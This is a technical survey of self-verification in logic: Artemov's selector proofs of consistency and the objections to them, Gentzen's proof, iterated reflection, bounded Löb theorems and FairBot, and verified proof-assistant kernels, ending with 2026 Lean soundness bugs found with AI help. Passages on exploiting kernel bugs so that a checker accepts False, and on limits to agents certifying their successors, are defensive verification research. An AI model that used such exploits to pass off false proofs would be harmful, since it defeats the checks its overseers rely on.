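¬Prf(0, 0 = 1), ¬Prf(1, 0 = 1), ¬Prf(2, 0 = 1), …

Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, uses non-standard models to argue that the single sentence Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent. A non-standard model satisfies every axiom of PA but contains infinite elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), there is a model where Con(PA) is false. In that model some infinite element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although no actual derivation corresponds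 to it. Adding Con(PA) to PA yields new theorems, whereas adding the series of sentences "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", one for each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, does not.

But the complaint applies to every general statement in PA. In "0 + x = x for every x", x also ranges over the infinite elements of such models, and nobody concludes that the statement is the wrong way to express a fact about ordinary numbers. Over the ordinary numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA has no derivation of 0 = 1.

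If PA is consistent, it proves each member of the series by calculation. Artemov agrees that this isn't yet a proof of consistency, and asks for what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a computable function s, the selector, and a proof in PA that s always succeeds:

PA ⊢ ∀x Prf(s(x), ¬Prf(x, 0 = 1))

In words, PA proves that for every x, s(x) is a proof that x is not a proof of a contradiction. Artemov (2024) argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that mathematicians use this format all the time. For instance, a textbook proves complete induction by showing how to derive it for any given formula from an ordinary induction axiom. No single sentence of PA covers all the formulas, but readers accept that arithmetic proves the principle.

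Artemov also discusses a puzzle from Moshe Vardi. PA^ω is the union of the theories obtained by starting with PA and repeatedly adding the consistency sentence of the current theory. Any derivation in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage, and the consistency of that stage is an axiom of PA^ω. Hence the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The puzzle is whether this argument counts as PA^ω proving its own consistency. Artemov answers that it does, by a selector proof. The argument handles each derivation using the consistency axiom for its stage, and it never yields the single sentence Con(PA^ω).

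### How the selector works

The obvious argument for PA's consistency is that the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false. PA cannot formalize this argument directly, because no formula of PA defines truth for all of its sentences. But for each n there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for Σₙ sentences, which have at most n alternating layers of "some" and "every". For each such sentence φ, PA proves Trₙ(φ) ↔ φ. It also proves ¬Trₙ(0 = 1).

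Artemov's selector takes a derivation D in PA and builds a proof as follows:

1. Join all the formulas in D into one long conjunction C, and compute an n large enough for Trₙ to apply to C.
2. Write out the PA-proof of C → Trₙ(C).
3. Prove C. This is easy, because D already derives every part of it.
4. Conclude Trₙ(C), so every line of D is true in the sense of Trₙ.
5. Prove ¬Trₙ(0 = 1).
6. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

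Each step is mechanical, and PA proves that the procedure always returns a valid proof. His 2026 version replaces step 3 with an induction along D, which shows that every axiom in D satisfies Trₙ and that the inference rules preserve this property.

Heck (2019) first objected in *Provability of Consistency* that PA has no formula Trₙ with n as a variable, but changed position eight days later. PA only has to prove that the right formula and the right proof exist for each D, and it can do that without a single truth formula that covers every D.

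### The same proof for inconsistent theories

A theory T is Artemov consistent if, for every n, T proves that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1. In a revised and more damaging objection, Heck showed that IΣ₁ proves the Artemov consistency of every theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, including inconsistent ones such as PA with the axiom 0 = 1.

The proof considers two cases. Let n be any number.

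- If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including the sentence that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1.
- If T is consistent, n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1. This is a fact about a calculation, so Robinson arithmetic proves it, and T does too.

The proof in IΣ₁ works whichever case holds. Heck compared the notion to Rosser consistency and credited Albert Visser with most of the technical facts.

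Heck's definition only requires that a proof exist for each n, while Artemov requires a function that returns it. Such a function can be defined directly by cases. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't, the function returns the calculation that shows this. If n does, the function extends that proof of 0 = 1 to a proof of "n is not a proof of 0 = 1", since anything follows from a contradiction. Grobner uses this function to extend Artemov's result to all theories with a modest amount of arithmetic, including the set theory ZF. He doesn't regard the result as a challenge to Gödel's theorem.

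Artemov had already described the two-case selector. He rejects it as contrived and calls the proof it supplies in the inconsistent case a "fake proof". He requires two things of a consistency proof: a sound informal mathematical argument, and a formalization of it in PA, which shows that the argument used no assumptions from outside PA. The selector lacks the sound argument. Artemov answers the complaint that this makes informal judgement part of the proof by saying that the argument from Gödel's theorem relies on such judgement too. Logicians discard Rosser's and Feferman's consistency statements and keep Con(PA) because they judge that Con(PA) has the right meaning.

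That reply has some force, since no formal test picks out the formula that means what we want. But a formula's meaning is fixed before anyone offers a proof of it, and a machine can then check the proof. With selectors, someone has to make that judgement about each proof. A checker given a selector s and the PA-proof that s succeeds can verify the contrived selector as well as Artemov's.

The partial-truth selector doesn't avoid the problem either. Artemov's 2024 paper applies it to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, without assuming consistency. Let T be PA plus the axiom 0 = 1, and let D be the one-line derivation "0 = 1". Then C is 0 = 1, and T proves both C, which is an axiom, and ¬Trₙ(0 = 1). The six steps therefore give a valid T-proof that D does not contain the line 0 = 1.

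Artemov would say that the informal argument fails for this T because one of its axioms is false. He concedes in the same paper that the value of such a proof depends on how far one trusts T. His answer to the older objection, that an inconsistent system proves its own consistency anyway, leads to the same point. The evidence comes from the informal argument, which convinces only readers who accept PA's axioms. Those readers do learn that one can argue for the consistency of each derivation without going beyond PA. A reader who doubts the induction axioms will find that the proofs the selector returns use them.

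### What a selector proof is equivalent to

A selector proof in PA establishes that, for every x, PA proves "x is not a proof of 0 = 1". To infer that no x is a proof of 0 = 1, one has to assume that these sentences are true because PA proves them, which is a form of reflection. PA cannot make this inference, because it would then prove Con(PA).

Artemov responds that he never takes that step. For a particular number n, explicit reflection (Prf(t, P) → P for a given t) lets PA derive "n is harmless" from "s(n) is a proof that n is harmless". He claims only this, one n at a time. This is also why selector proofs add no theorems to PA. On this reading, the disagreement is over whether a method for handling each derivation counts as a consistency proof, not over the mathematics.

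Elijah Gadsby's results help to decide how much the name is worth. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side, but proves that for any property F that a program can decide,

T selector-proves F exactly when T ⊢ Con(T) → ∀x F(x).

The proof from right to left repeats Heck's two cases. For the other direction, if T is consistent, then whatever it proves about a particular calculation is correct.

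Let F(x) be "x is not a proof of 0 = 1 in W", for some theory W. Then T selector-proves the consistency of W exactly when T proves that if T is consistent, so is W. Gadsby credits this result to Ignjatović. If W is T itself, T only has to prove Con(T) → Con(T), which every theory proves. So we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it has a selector proof of its own consistency. Any interest in Artemov's selector proof must come from the particular argument it uses.

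The equivalence also explains why PA cannot selector-prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out to Artemov in 2019.

1. A PA-proof of □(0 = 1) would give a contradiction in PA + Con(PA). So PA proves that, for every x, some PA-proof shows that x does not prove □(0 = 1).
2. Reason in PA, and assume □□(0 = 1). Then some x is a proof of □(0 = 1), and PA proves that it is, by calculation.
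3. By step 1, PA also proves that x is not such a proof. So PA is inconsistent, which means □(0 = 1).
4. Therefore PA proves □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem it proves □(0 = 1), which is impossible because PA is sound.

Selector proofs are still useful for comparing theories. PA selector-proves the consistency of PA plus its own "slow consistency", a weakened consistency statement that PA does not prove. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used selectors to show that PA plus slow consistency is consistent if PA is. PA also has a selector proof that every Goodstein sequence, a sequence of numbers that first grows enormously, eventually falls to zero. PA can prove this for each starting number, but it cannot prove the single statement that covers all of them.

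Gadsby also identified which selector proofs the second incompleteness theorem rules out. A selector proof is compact if all the proofs it returns use axioms from one finite part of PA. PA proves reflection for each of its finite parts, so it can turn a compact selector proof into a proof of the single sentence ∀x F(x). Conversely, any proof of that sentence uses finitely many axioms and gives a compact selector proof. Lev Beklemishev had asked which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem prohibits, and in *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) takes this result to show that it prohibits the compact ones. His own selector needs stronger induction axioms as the formulas in D become more complex, so no finite set of axioms justifies all its outputs.

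Chow (2019) did not find the proposal new. In *Forward*, a message to the same mailing list as Heck's, Chow compared it to the familiar fact that ZF proves, for any given finite set of its own axioms, that the set has a model.

### Proofs that nobody has seen

Artemov claims that his result removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, since formal systems face "no intrinsic logical barrier preventing self-verification of their actual derivations". The word "actual" limits this claim to derivations that the system has. Suppose a program that reasons in PA receives a report from another program that a PA-proof of P exists, but doesn't receive the proof. To accept P, it needs □P → P. The selector cannot help, because it takes a derivation as its input and the program doesn't have one.

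If the program does have the derivation, it doesn't need the selector. It can check the derivation line by line and accept P by explicit reflection. It can read the last line to find out whether the derivation ends in 0 = 1.

Artemov makes a stronger claim about software verification. When PA proves that every x has a checkable property Q, a user ordinarily assumes that PA is consistent before relying on Q for a particular x. He argues that the user no longer needs this assumption, since PA proves its own consistency. But if PA proved the general statement and Q(5) were false, there would be a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA. Given this derivation, the selector would return a PA-proof that it is not a derivation of 0 = 1, which would not help a user who had relied on Q(5).

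Selector proofs do not ease the restriction on trusting unseen proofs in advance. They add no theorems to PA, so by Löb's theorem PA still proves □P → P only when it proves P. PA also lacks the weaker guarantee of a selector proof that covers reports of provability. It proves the conditional Prf(t, □P) → P for any particular t and P, but Gadsby shows that it has no selector proof of the whole series, even when P is 0 = 1. Stacking selectors does not help, since one layer already proves whatever two layers prove. A program that receives a proof of □P can search for a proof of P, and if PA is sound the search will succeed, but PA cannot guarantee in advance that all such searches will.

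## Certifying a system from a stronger theory, or only up to a bound

Mathematicians have several proofs that PA is consistent, and each relies on something PA cannot prove. The most familiar is that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, an argument that can be formalised in ZFC, the standard system of set theory. Chow (2018) explains in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that this argument assumes every formula of PA, however many layers of "some" and "every" it has, expresses a definite property of numbers. Someone who doubts PA may well doubt this too. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky said in 2010 that the standard consistency proofs did not convince him, and he suspected someone might one day find a contradiction in PA.

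### Gentzen's proof

The second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of Con(PA) in PA, or in any system whose theorems PA includes. But a system that proves Con(PA) need not contain all of PA. Gerhard Gentzen's proof, which Rathjen's *The art of ordinal analysis* dates to 1936, needs only a very weak system, primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), and one extra principle. PRA does not refer to infinite sets, and logicians widely accept it as finitary in Hilbert's sense. Some have doubted even PRA. Edward Nelson announced in about 2011 that a fragment of it was inconsistent, but withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao found an error.

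Logicians usually state the extra principle as induction up to the ordinal ε₀. Chow gives a version that mentions only finite lists. It starts with the empty list, (), and builds further lists whose entries are lists already built, such as (()) and ((), ()). Of two lists, the larger is the one with the larger entry at the first place where they differ, or the longer one if it merely continues the other. Chow's version keeps only the lists whose entries never increase from left to right, at every level of nesting. These lists are notations for the ordinals below ε₀. The empty list stands for 0, (()) for 1, ((), ()) for 2, and ((())) for ω, which is larger than every finite number.

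The principle is that no program can print a sequence of these lists that gets smaller forever. Suppose a sequence starts at ((())). The next list must contain n empty lists and nothing else, for some number n, and at most n more steps can follow. There is no limit on n in advance, but the sequence must end. Lists with deeper nesting allow much longer descents, which end for similar reasons.

For any fixed depth of nesting, PA can prove that every such descent ends. The proof for each depth applies the results for smaller depths to more complex formulas. No single PA-proof covers all depths, whereas Gentzen's principle does.

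Chow follows William Tait in describing a game that connects the lists with PA-proofs. The board holds some sentences, and a player wins when it contains a true calculation, such as 2 + 2 = 4. If the player points to a sentence of the form "A or B" or "some x has this property", they choose one of its parts or instances and add it to the board. If the sentence has the form "A and B" or "every x has this property", an opponent chooses the part or instance, which replaces the sentence. The argument uses winning strategies in place of truth. Gentzen showed how to convert any PA-proof into a winning strategy for the sentence it proves, using the ordinals to show that play always ends. Nobody can win from 0 = 1, which is a false calculation with no parts, so PA does not prove it. PRA can carry out every step of this argument except the appeal to the descent principle.

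Gentzen's proof is persuasive because it replaces induction for arbitrarily complex properties with one statement about programs that print finite lists, which a reader can examine separately. Voevodsky objected that Gentzen had merely declared this principle self-evident. Chow replies that Gentzen argued for it by induction, and that the objection makes sense only if a consistency proof has to use a strictly weaker system, in which case no consistency proof could satisfy it. A better objection is that the known arguments for the principle seem to be infinitary, although the principle itself is finitary, and that there is in general no way to compute when a descent will end. A reader who rejects infinitary arguments has no reason to accept Gentzen's proof, but also has to give up much of ordinary mathematics, including the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem that every bounded infinite sequence has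 a convergent subsequence. Harvey Friedman showed that if PA is inconsistent, then so is a weak base system together with this theorem for rational numbers.

Anyone judging such a proof must also check that the ordering is a natural one. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) reports Georg Kreisel's result that induction along a contrived description of ω, the ordinary order of the natural numbers, can prove the consistency of any reasonable theory T. One such description follows the ordinary order until a contradiction in T turns up, then places each new number below all the earlier ones. This is the ordinary order if T is consistent, but it descends forever if T is inconsistent. Induction along it therefore implies Con(T), but nobody could know the induction is valid without already knowing that T is consistent.

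### Adding consistency axioms without end

Someone who trusts PA can also keep adding consistency axioms, as in Vardi's puzzle:

- T₀ = PA
- T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)
- T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on.

Their union, T_ω, is the theory called PA^ω in the puzzle. Adding Con(T_ω) gives T_ω₊₁, and the process can continue through larger ordinals. Turing asked in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) whether continuing far enough could solve every problem of arithmetic.

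For Π₁ sentences the answer is yes, but for a disappointing reason. Let M be any program that runs forever. Aaronson, in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, describes another program that lists the axioms of a theory U as follows:

1. Print the axioms of PA.
2. For t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, print Con(T_t) if M is still running after t steps, and Con(U) if it has stopped.

The program can use the self-reference method from the diagonal lemma to refer to the theory it is listing. Since M never stops, U has exactly the axioms of T_ω. If M did stop, U would contain its own consistency statement and would be inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. PA proves this conditional, so U + Con(U), which is a version of T_ω₊₁, proves that M runs forever.

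The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the axioms Con(T₀), Con(T₁) and so on contribute nothing to the result. One could equally well describe PA as "the axioms of PA, together with 0 = 1 if M ever stops". If the theory described this way is consistent, then M never stops. A program can list the axioms from this description, but checking that such a program exists is not enough. To know which theory it lists, the reader also has to know whether M stops. Turing understood this and wrote that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value".

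Turing hoped to go beyond Π₁ sentences by adding reflection (□P → P for every sentence P) instead of Con(T) at each step. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this does not reach every true sentence. If □P is false, the reflection instance follows from ¬□P, which is a true Π₁ sentence. If □P is true, the previous stage already proves P, and therefore the instance. So everything the chain proves follows from PA together with all true Π₁ sentences, and the chain cannot prove some true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y".

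Feferman then used a stronger principle, uniform reflection, for every formula φ:

∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x))

In words, whenever the theory proves φ of a particular number, φ is true of that number. Iterating this principle does reach every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman's proof needed ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). In *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger lowered the bound to ωⁿ + 1 for true sentences whose quantifiers form 2n + 1 alternating layers, starting with "every". They also proved that this bound is sharp.

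For any sentence φ, the simplest of their proofs constructs a computable ordering that has no infinite descent exactly when φ is true. Iterating uniform reflection along this ordering gives a theory that proves induction along it, and therefore proves φ. But using the theory to justify φ is circular, because to trust the theory one has to know that the ordering has no infinite descent, which is equivalent to φ.

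With a natural ordering and a straightforward list of axioms, the chain is still useful, since T₅ proves the consistency of T₄. But relying on that proof requires a reason to trust T₅. Anyone who believes that PA is sound already has a reason to trust T₅ and every other finite stage, but these theories all contain PA, so they offer nothing to someone who doubts it. There is also no simple rule for continuing the chain so that it eventually proves every true Π₁ sentence. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that any path through the ordinal notations that achieves this is more complex than the system of notations itself.

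### Certifying finite parts of PA

Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA can prove the consistency of each finite set S of its own axioms. PA can convert any derivation of 0 = 1 from S into one whose formulas stay below a fixed complexity n, which depends only on S. A single partial truth formula Trₙ therefore works for all the converted derivations, whereas Artemov's selector chooses one to fit each derivation. PA can then prove, by one induction on the number of lines, that every line of every converted derivation is true in the sense of Trₙ. Since PA also proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, it proves that S is consistent.

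If n is also large enough for a given P, the same argument shows that PA proves "if S proves P, then P". A program that reasons in PA can therefore accept P on a report that S proves it, without seeing the proof. This doesn't extend to reports about PA's own proofs, because by Löb's theorem PA proves "if PA proves P, then P" only when it already proves P.

The proof uses induction for a formula containing Trₙ, and S cannot prove everything the argument needs, or it would prove its own consistency. The certifying system must have stronger axioms than the system it certifies, so if an agent approves its successors in this way, each is weaker than the last.

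Let S_k be the set of PA's axioms with codes up to k. PA proves Con(S_k) for each particular k, but if PA is consistent, it does not prove the single statement "for every k, S_k is consistent". PA proves that this statement is equivalent to Con(PA), because any derivation of a contradiction uses finitely many axioms. Suppose PA did prove the statement. The proof would also use finitely many axioms, all of them in some S_m, and we can choose m large enough for the second incompleteness theorem to apply to S_m. Then S_m would prove the consistency of every S_k, including its own, and would be inconsistent.

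The separate proofs need stronger induction axioms as k grows, as do the proofs that Artemov's selector returns, so they do not combine into a single proof.

### Certifying proofs up to a given length

Another option is to consider only proofs up to a given length. Let Con_T(n) be the statement that no T-proof with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If this is true, even a weak theory can prove it by checking every string of up to n symbols. The number of strings grows exponentially with n, so this soon becomes impractical.

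*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) describes a much shorter proof. A derivation of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so a partial truth definition is enough to show that all its lines are true. Pudlák proved in 1986 that this gives a proof in T whose length is at most polynomial in n. The result covers PA, ZF and a wide class of finitely axiomatised theories.

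Friedman had already shown in 1979 that, for some ε > 0 that depends on the theory T, every T-proof of Con_T(n) has at least n^ε symbols. The argument uses a sentence δ(n) which states that δ(n) itself has no T-proof of at most n symbols. If T is consistent, δ(n) is true, so any T-proof of it has more than n symbols. But T has a short derivation of δ(n) from a bounded consistency statement, so a very short proof of that statement would give a proof of δ(n) with at most n symbols, a contradiction.

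For finitely axiomatised theories that can code finite sequences, Pudlák found closer bounds, in a proof system that allows one to name an object once its existence has been proved. Up to constant factors, the length lies between n/(log n)² and n. Take n = 1,000,000, whose base-2 logarithm is about 20. If we set the unknown constant factors to 1 for illustration, the sizes are:

| Task | Approximate size |
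|---|---|
| Writing n in binary | 20 digits |
| Proof of Con_T(n) in T, lower bound | 2,500 symbols |
| Proof of Con_T(n) in T, upper bound | 1,000,000 symbols |
| Checking every binary string of up to n symbols | a number of strings with about 301,000 digits |

These bounds do not settle whether a proof of Con_T(n) can itself fit within n symbols.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) notes that the lower bound also gives another proof of the second incompleteness theorem. If T proved Con(T), substituting n would give a proof of Con_T(n) in only about log n symbols, which for large n is shorter than Friedman's bound allows. T + Con(T) does prove Con(T), so the same substitution gives very short proofs of the statements Con_T(n), which have much longer proofs in T.

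A proof of Con_T(n) in T is no more reassuring than a proof of Con(T) in T would be, so a sceptic would want the proof in a weaker theory, as Hilbert did. If Con_T(n) is true, a weaker theory S can always prove it by checking every string, but Pudlák conjectures that S generally has no much faster method. Specifically, his conjecture is that if T proves the consistency of S, then no polynomial in n bounds the lengths of S-proofs of Con_T(n). Proving this would be extremely hard, because it would imply that P ≠ NP, the best-known open conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. Strengthening S does not always make the proofs this long. Pavel Hrubeš found that certain true sentences that S cannot prove can be added to it while S keeps polynomial-length proofs of the enlarged theory's bounded consistency.

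### Löb's theorem with limited proof lengths

Real programs can only search for proofs up to some length. Since Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, one might hope that such a program could prove that its own limited searches are reliable.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that rules this out in general. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. The theorem has three conditions:

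- The proof system can represent every computable function, can write a number k in about log k symbols and allows abbreviations.
- A function E bounds the cost of verifying a proof within the system, so that the system proves □ₖP → □_E(k) □ₖP.
- The search limit f(k) is computable and eventually grows faster than E(c log k), for every constant c.

Under these conditions, if

T ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k))

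then there is a number k̂ such that

T ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).

Critch estimates that E is roughly linear for practical proof checkers. The limit f(k) then only has to grow faster than log k, so f(k) = k and f(k) = √k both qualify. This requirement excludes few useful searches, since writing out a large k in p(k) already takes about log k symbols.

The proof follows the derivation of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths. The self-referential sentence L becomes a formula ψ(k), and T proves, in a proof of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Specialising this proof to a particular k adds only about log k characters. For large k, the resulting proof is therefore within the length bound stated in ψ(k), and the rest of the argument proceeds as before.

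Critch applies the theorem to FairBot, a program that plays a game where each player cooperates or defects and can read the other's source code. FairBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Let p(k) be the statement that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. By FairBot's design, T proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k at once, so by the theorem the copies cooperate when k is large enough. This is surprising, because it seems that both searches will run out and both programs will defect. The dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked all guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

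Critch's theorem also limits what T can prove about a verifier that checks safety properties. Let p(k) be "program number k never prints a negative number", and suppose that the verifier accepts program k if it finds a proof of p(k) with at most k characters. If T is consistent, it cannot prove that every program the verifier accepts has this property. If it could, then by Critch's theorem it would also prove that every program after some point has the property. But infinitely many programs do print negative numbers, and T can refute p(k) for each of them with a proof that traces the program's run, so T would be inconsistent.

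T can still prove the guarantee for any one program and any fixed limit. The argument is the same as for explicit reflection, except that the proof may have to check every string up to the limit instead of just one. The guarantee covers even unseen proofs within the limit, but raising the limit requires a new proof of the guarantee.

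## Verifying a proof checker inside a proof checker

People write long formal proofs in proof assistants, programs that check every step mechanically. These programs are large, but in most designs a small part, the kernel, determines which statements count as theorems. Engineers have tried to prove several kernels correct, sometimes inside the kernel's own proof assistant, which is the closest existing practice comes to self-certification.

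### What "verified" can mean

Let T be the logic that a kernel implements, and let Accepts(x, P) mean that the kernel accepts x as a proof of P. The kernel implements T correctly if, for all x and P,

Accepts(x, P) → Prf(x, P)

Gödel's theorem does not stop a theory T from proving that its own kernel accepts only proofs that follow T's rules, because this claim only compares a program with a list of rules. The rules may still be unsound. If 0 = 1 were an axiom of T, a correct kernel would accept it. A correct kernel may also reject valid proofs, for instance because it runs out of memory.

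Whether T is consistent is a separate matter. Users would most like to know that the kernel never accepts a proof of 0 = 1, which is true if T is consistent and the kernel implements it correctly. But if T can prove that the kernel accepts every valid proof, then T can derive Con(T) from the statement "the kernel never accepts a proof of 0 = 1". In that case, by the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove that statement.

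### HOL Light

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), in which one can make general statements about functions and sets as well as about individual objects. Its kernel consists of about 400 lines in the programming language OCaml. Only the kernel can create an object of type "theorem", so faulty code elsewhere may fail to find a proof but should not be able to turn a false statement into a theorem. In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, modelled this kernel in HOL Light itself and proved two theorems there:

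- HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL)
- HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − ∞)

I is an additional axiom about sets, and HOL − ∞ is HOL without its axiom of infinity.

Both proofs interpret every type of HOL as a set and then show, as in the usual argument for PA's consistency, that the rules preserve truth. The basic types are bool, which contains the two truth values, and ind, which the axiom of infinity makes infinite. For any two types there is also a type of functions from one to the other. HOL therefore contains ind, ind → bool, (ind → bool) → bool and so on, and each of these needs a larger infinite set than the one before. HOL cannot prove that any single set is large enough to hold them all. Axiom I supplies one that is larger than the set of natural numbers and also larger than the collection of subsets of any set smaller than itself. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists, so few mathematicians would object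 to I.

Without the axiom of infinity, the type ind can have a single element. Every type is then finite, so the set of natural numbers is large enough to contain them all, and Harrison needs no new axiom. The two proofs are otherwise almost identical, so the second incompleteness theorem requires only one extra assumption, that a large enough set exists.

The version without infinity is still useful because almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems have involved renaming variables, and these bugs produce a contradiction with or without infinity. HOL distinguishes variables by type as well as by name. For example, a function can take a truth value x and return a different variable, also named x, whose type α is still open. Substituting bool for α without renaming either variable merges the two and turns this constant function into the identity function. Harrison proved that HOL Light's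 fairly complicated renaming procedure avoids such mistakes.

Harrison's model leaves out the rules for introducing definitions and simplifies some features of OCaml. At the time, OCaml programs could alter a string after creating it, and Harrison knew this could bypass the kernel's protection.

The verification also risks circularity, since a bug in HOL Light could have let a false correctness theorem through. Harrison thinks a bug never seen elsewhere is unlikely to appear in just this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but very different code. Both answers are reasonable if errors are accidental, but they are weaker if whoever produced the proof was searching for bugs to exploit.

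### From Milawa to Candle

Jared Davis's proof assistant Milawa, from 2009, used self-verification to extend its own checker. The core checker accepts only very small steps, which makes proofs long. Davis wrote a series of more capable checkers and gave the core a proof that whatever the second checker accepts also has a core proof:

Accepts₂(x, P) → □P

The conclusion is □P rather than P, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. Milawa then switches to the second checker and accepts P without constructing the core proof. This step infers P from a proof of □P, which is safe for a sound system but would fail for an unsound one like N, the theory that proves its own inconsistency. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved Milawa sound in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light. They needed no special axiom, because HOL is much stronger than Milawa's logic of recursive functions.

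After a 2011 talk about verifying the software that runs Milawa, Freek Wiedijk asked whether the software that runs HOL Light could be verified too. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's soundness proof to the rules for definitions. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that it follows the rules of the logic. HOL cannot construct a universe of sets large enough to interpret itself, so they listed the properties such a universe must have and proved soundness for any universe that has them. Their theorem therefore takes as a hypothesis the assumption that Harrison stated as an axiom.

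Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted a reflection principle for HOL, which would connect statements about a copy of HOL formalised inside HOL with the statements themselves. This goal was more ambitious than Harrison's and required a stronger assumption. They assumed a "large enough" type, intended to match the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Standard set theory cannot prove that an infinite size this large exists, though it can prove the existence of the set that Harrison's axiom requires.

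The CakeML work led to Candle, a verified clone of HOL Light. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) proves in HOL4 that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic, and the theorem covers the machine code that runs. Myreen (2023) added a function for fast computation to Candle's kernel, which required extending the soundness proof. The function made some proofs faster by several orders of magnitude. Other projects add such features to their kernels without a proof, which has led to bugs.

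### MetaRocq and Lean4Lean

The proof assistants Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use type theory, which treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a program of that type. To check a proof, the kernel checks the program's type, and it often has to run parts of programs to find out whether two types are equal.

The MetaRocq project describes Rocq's theory in Rocq and verifies a checker for it. Rocq admits only functions that always terminate, so the checker has to terminate too. It does if the theory is normalising, meaning that every computation with a well-typed expression ends. But normalisation would also imply consistency, because a proof of False, run to the end, would have to start with one of the basic constructions for False, and there are none. Rocq therefore cannot prove normalisation for its own full theory, and MetaRocq assumes it. In HOL one can verify the implementation without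 assuming anything that implies consistency, but MetaRocq needs such an assumption because its checker has to run the programs it checks. Carneiro (2024) points out in *Lean4Lean* that MetaRocq also takes as an axiom that the guard checker, which decides whether recursive definitions are acceptable, behaves correctly. This component has caused soundness bugs.

Normalisation cannot be assumed for Lean, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed a well-typed Lean expression whose computation never ends. Carneiro's checker Lean4Lean, a program in Lean that checks Lean proofs, therefore keeps a counter and stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls to certain functions. This limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. The counter guarantees that the checker terminates, so one can prove theorems about it in Lean as about any ordinary function. A correctness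 proof then has to cover only the inputs the checker accepts.

Carneiro (2025) reports that Lean4Lean runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official C++ kernel, and that the verification effort has already exposed one soundness bug, since fixed. Lean4Lean can also check its own source code. This is a good test of whether it can handle a large program but weak evidence of soundness, because a checker that accepted every input would also accept its own source.

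### What the user still has to trust

A complete proof that a kernel implements its logic leaves a good deal outside, which engineers call the trusted base:

- The statement of the theorem. The kernel checks that the proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether the statement and its definitions mean what they should.
- The parser and the display. If they mistranslate, the user reads one formula while the kernel checks another.
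- The formal description of the logic, against which the verifiers compared the code.
- The proof assistant that checked the verification.
- The compiler, the runtime system that manages memory while the program runs, and any libraries.
- The operating system and the hardware.

Candle's proof removes the compiler from this list, but it still relies on HOL4 and on a mathematical model of the processor. Other systems rely on more. Lean, for example, uses GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean accept incorrect results, and Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until August 2026.

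A fault outside the kernel can look the same to a user as one inside it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The security firm found the underlying fault, in a low-level function for cutting text strings, while testing a new code review method with the language model GPT-5.6. Proofs in Lean about such a function use a mathematical definition, while the computer runs separate, faster code. The Lean developers later corrected a mismatch between the definition and the code.

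### Soundness bugs found in 2026

Between July and September 2026, people using AI systems found several ways to make Lean accept a proof of False, from which any statement can be proved. The details in the table come from the developers' 2026 release notes for Lean 4.32.1, 4.32.2 and 4.33.1. Nanoda is an independent checker for Lean proofs. Comparator is the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive.

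| Fault | Found by | Effect on other checks | Fix released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in certain definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Needs hostile code in the same process as the kernel; comparator unaffected | 22 July |
| Unchecked parts of nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Works through comparator; nanoda does not share the bug | 28 July |
| Equality test whose answers depended on earlier queries | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda catches both known exploits | 21 August |
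| Faulty test for whether a type is a proposition | Selsam, with internal models | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; the developers believe Lean4Lean is unaffected | 21 August |
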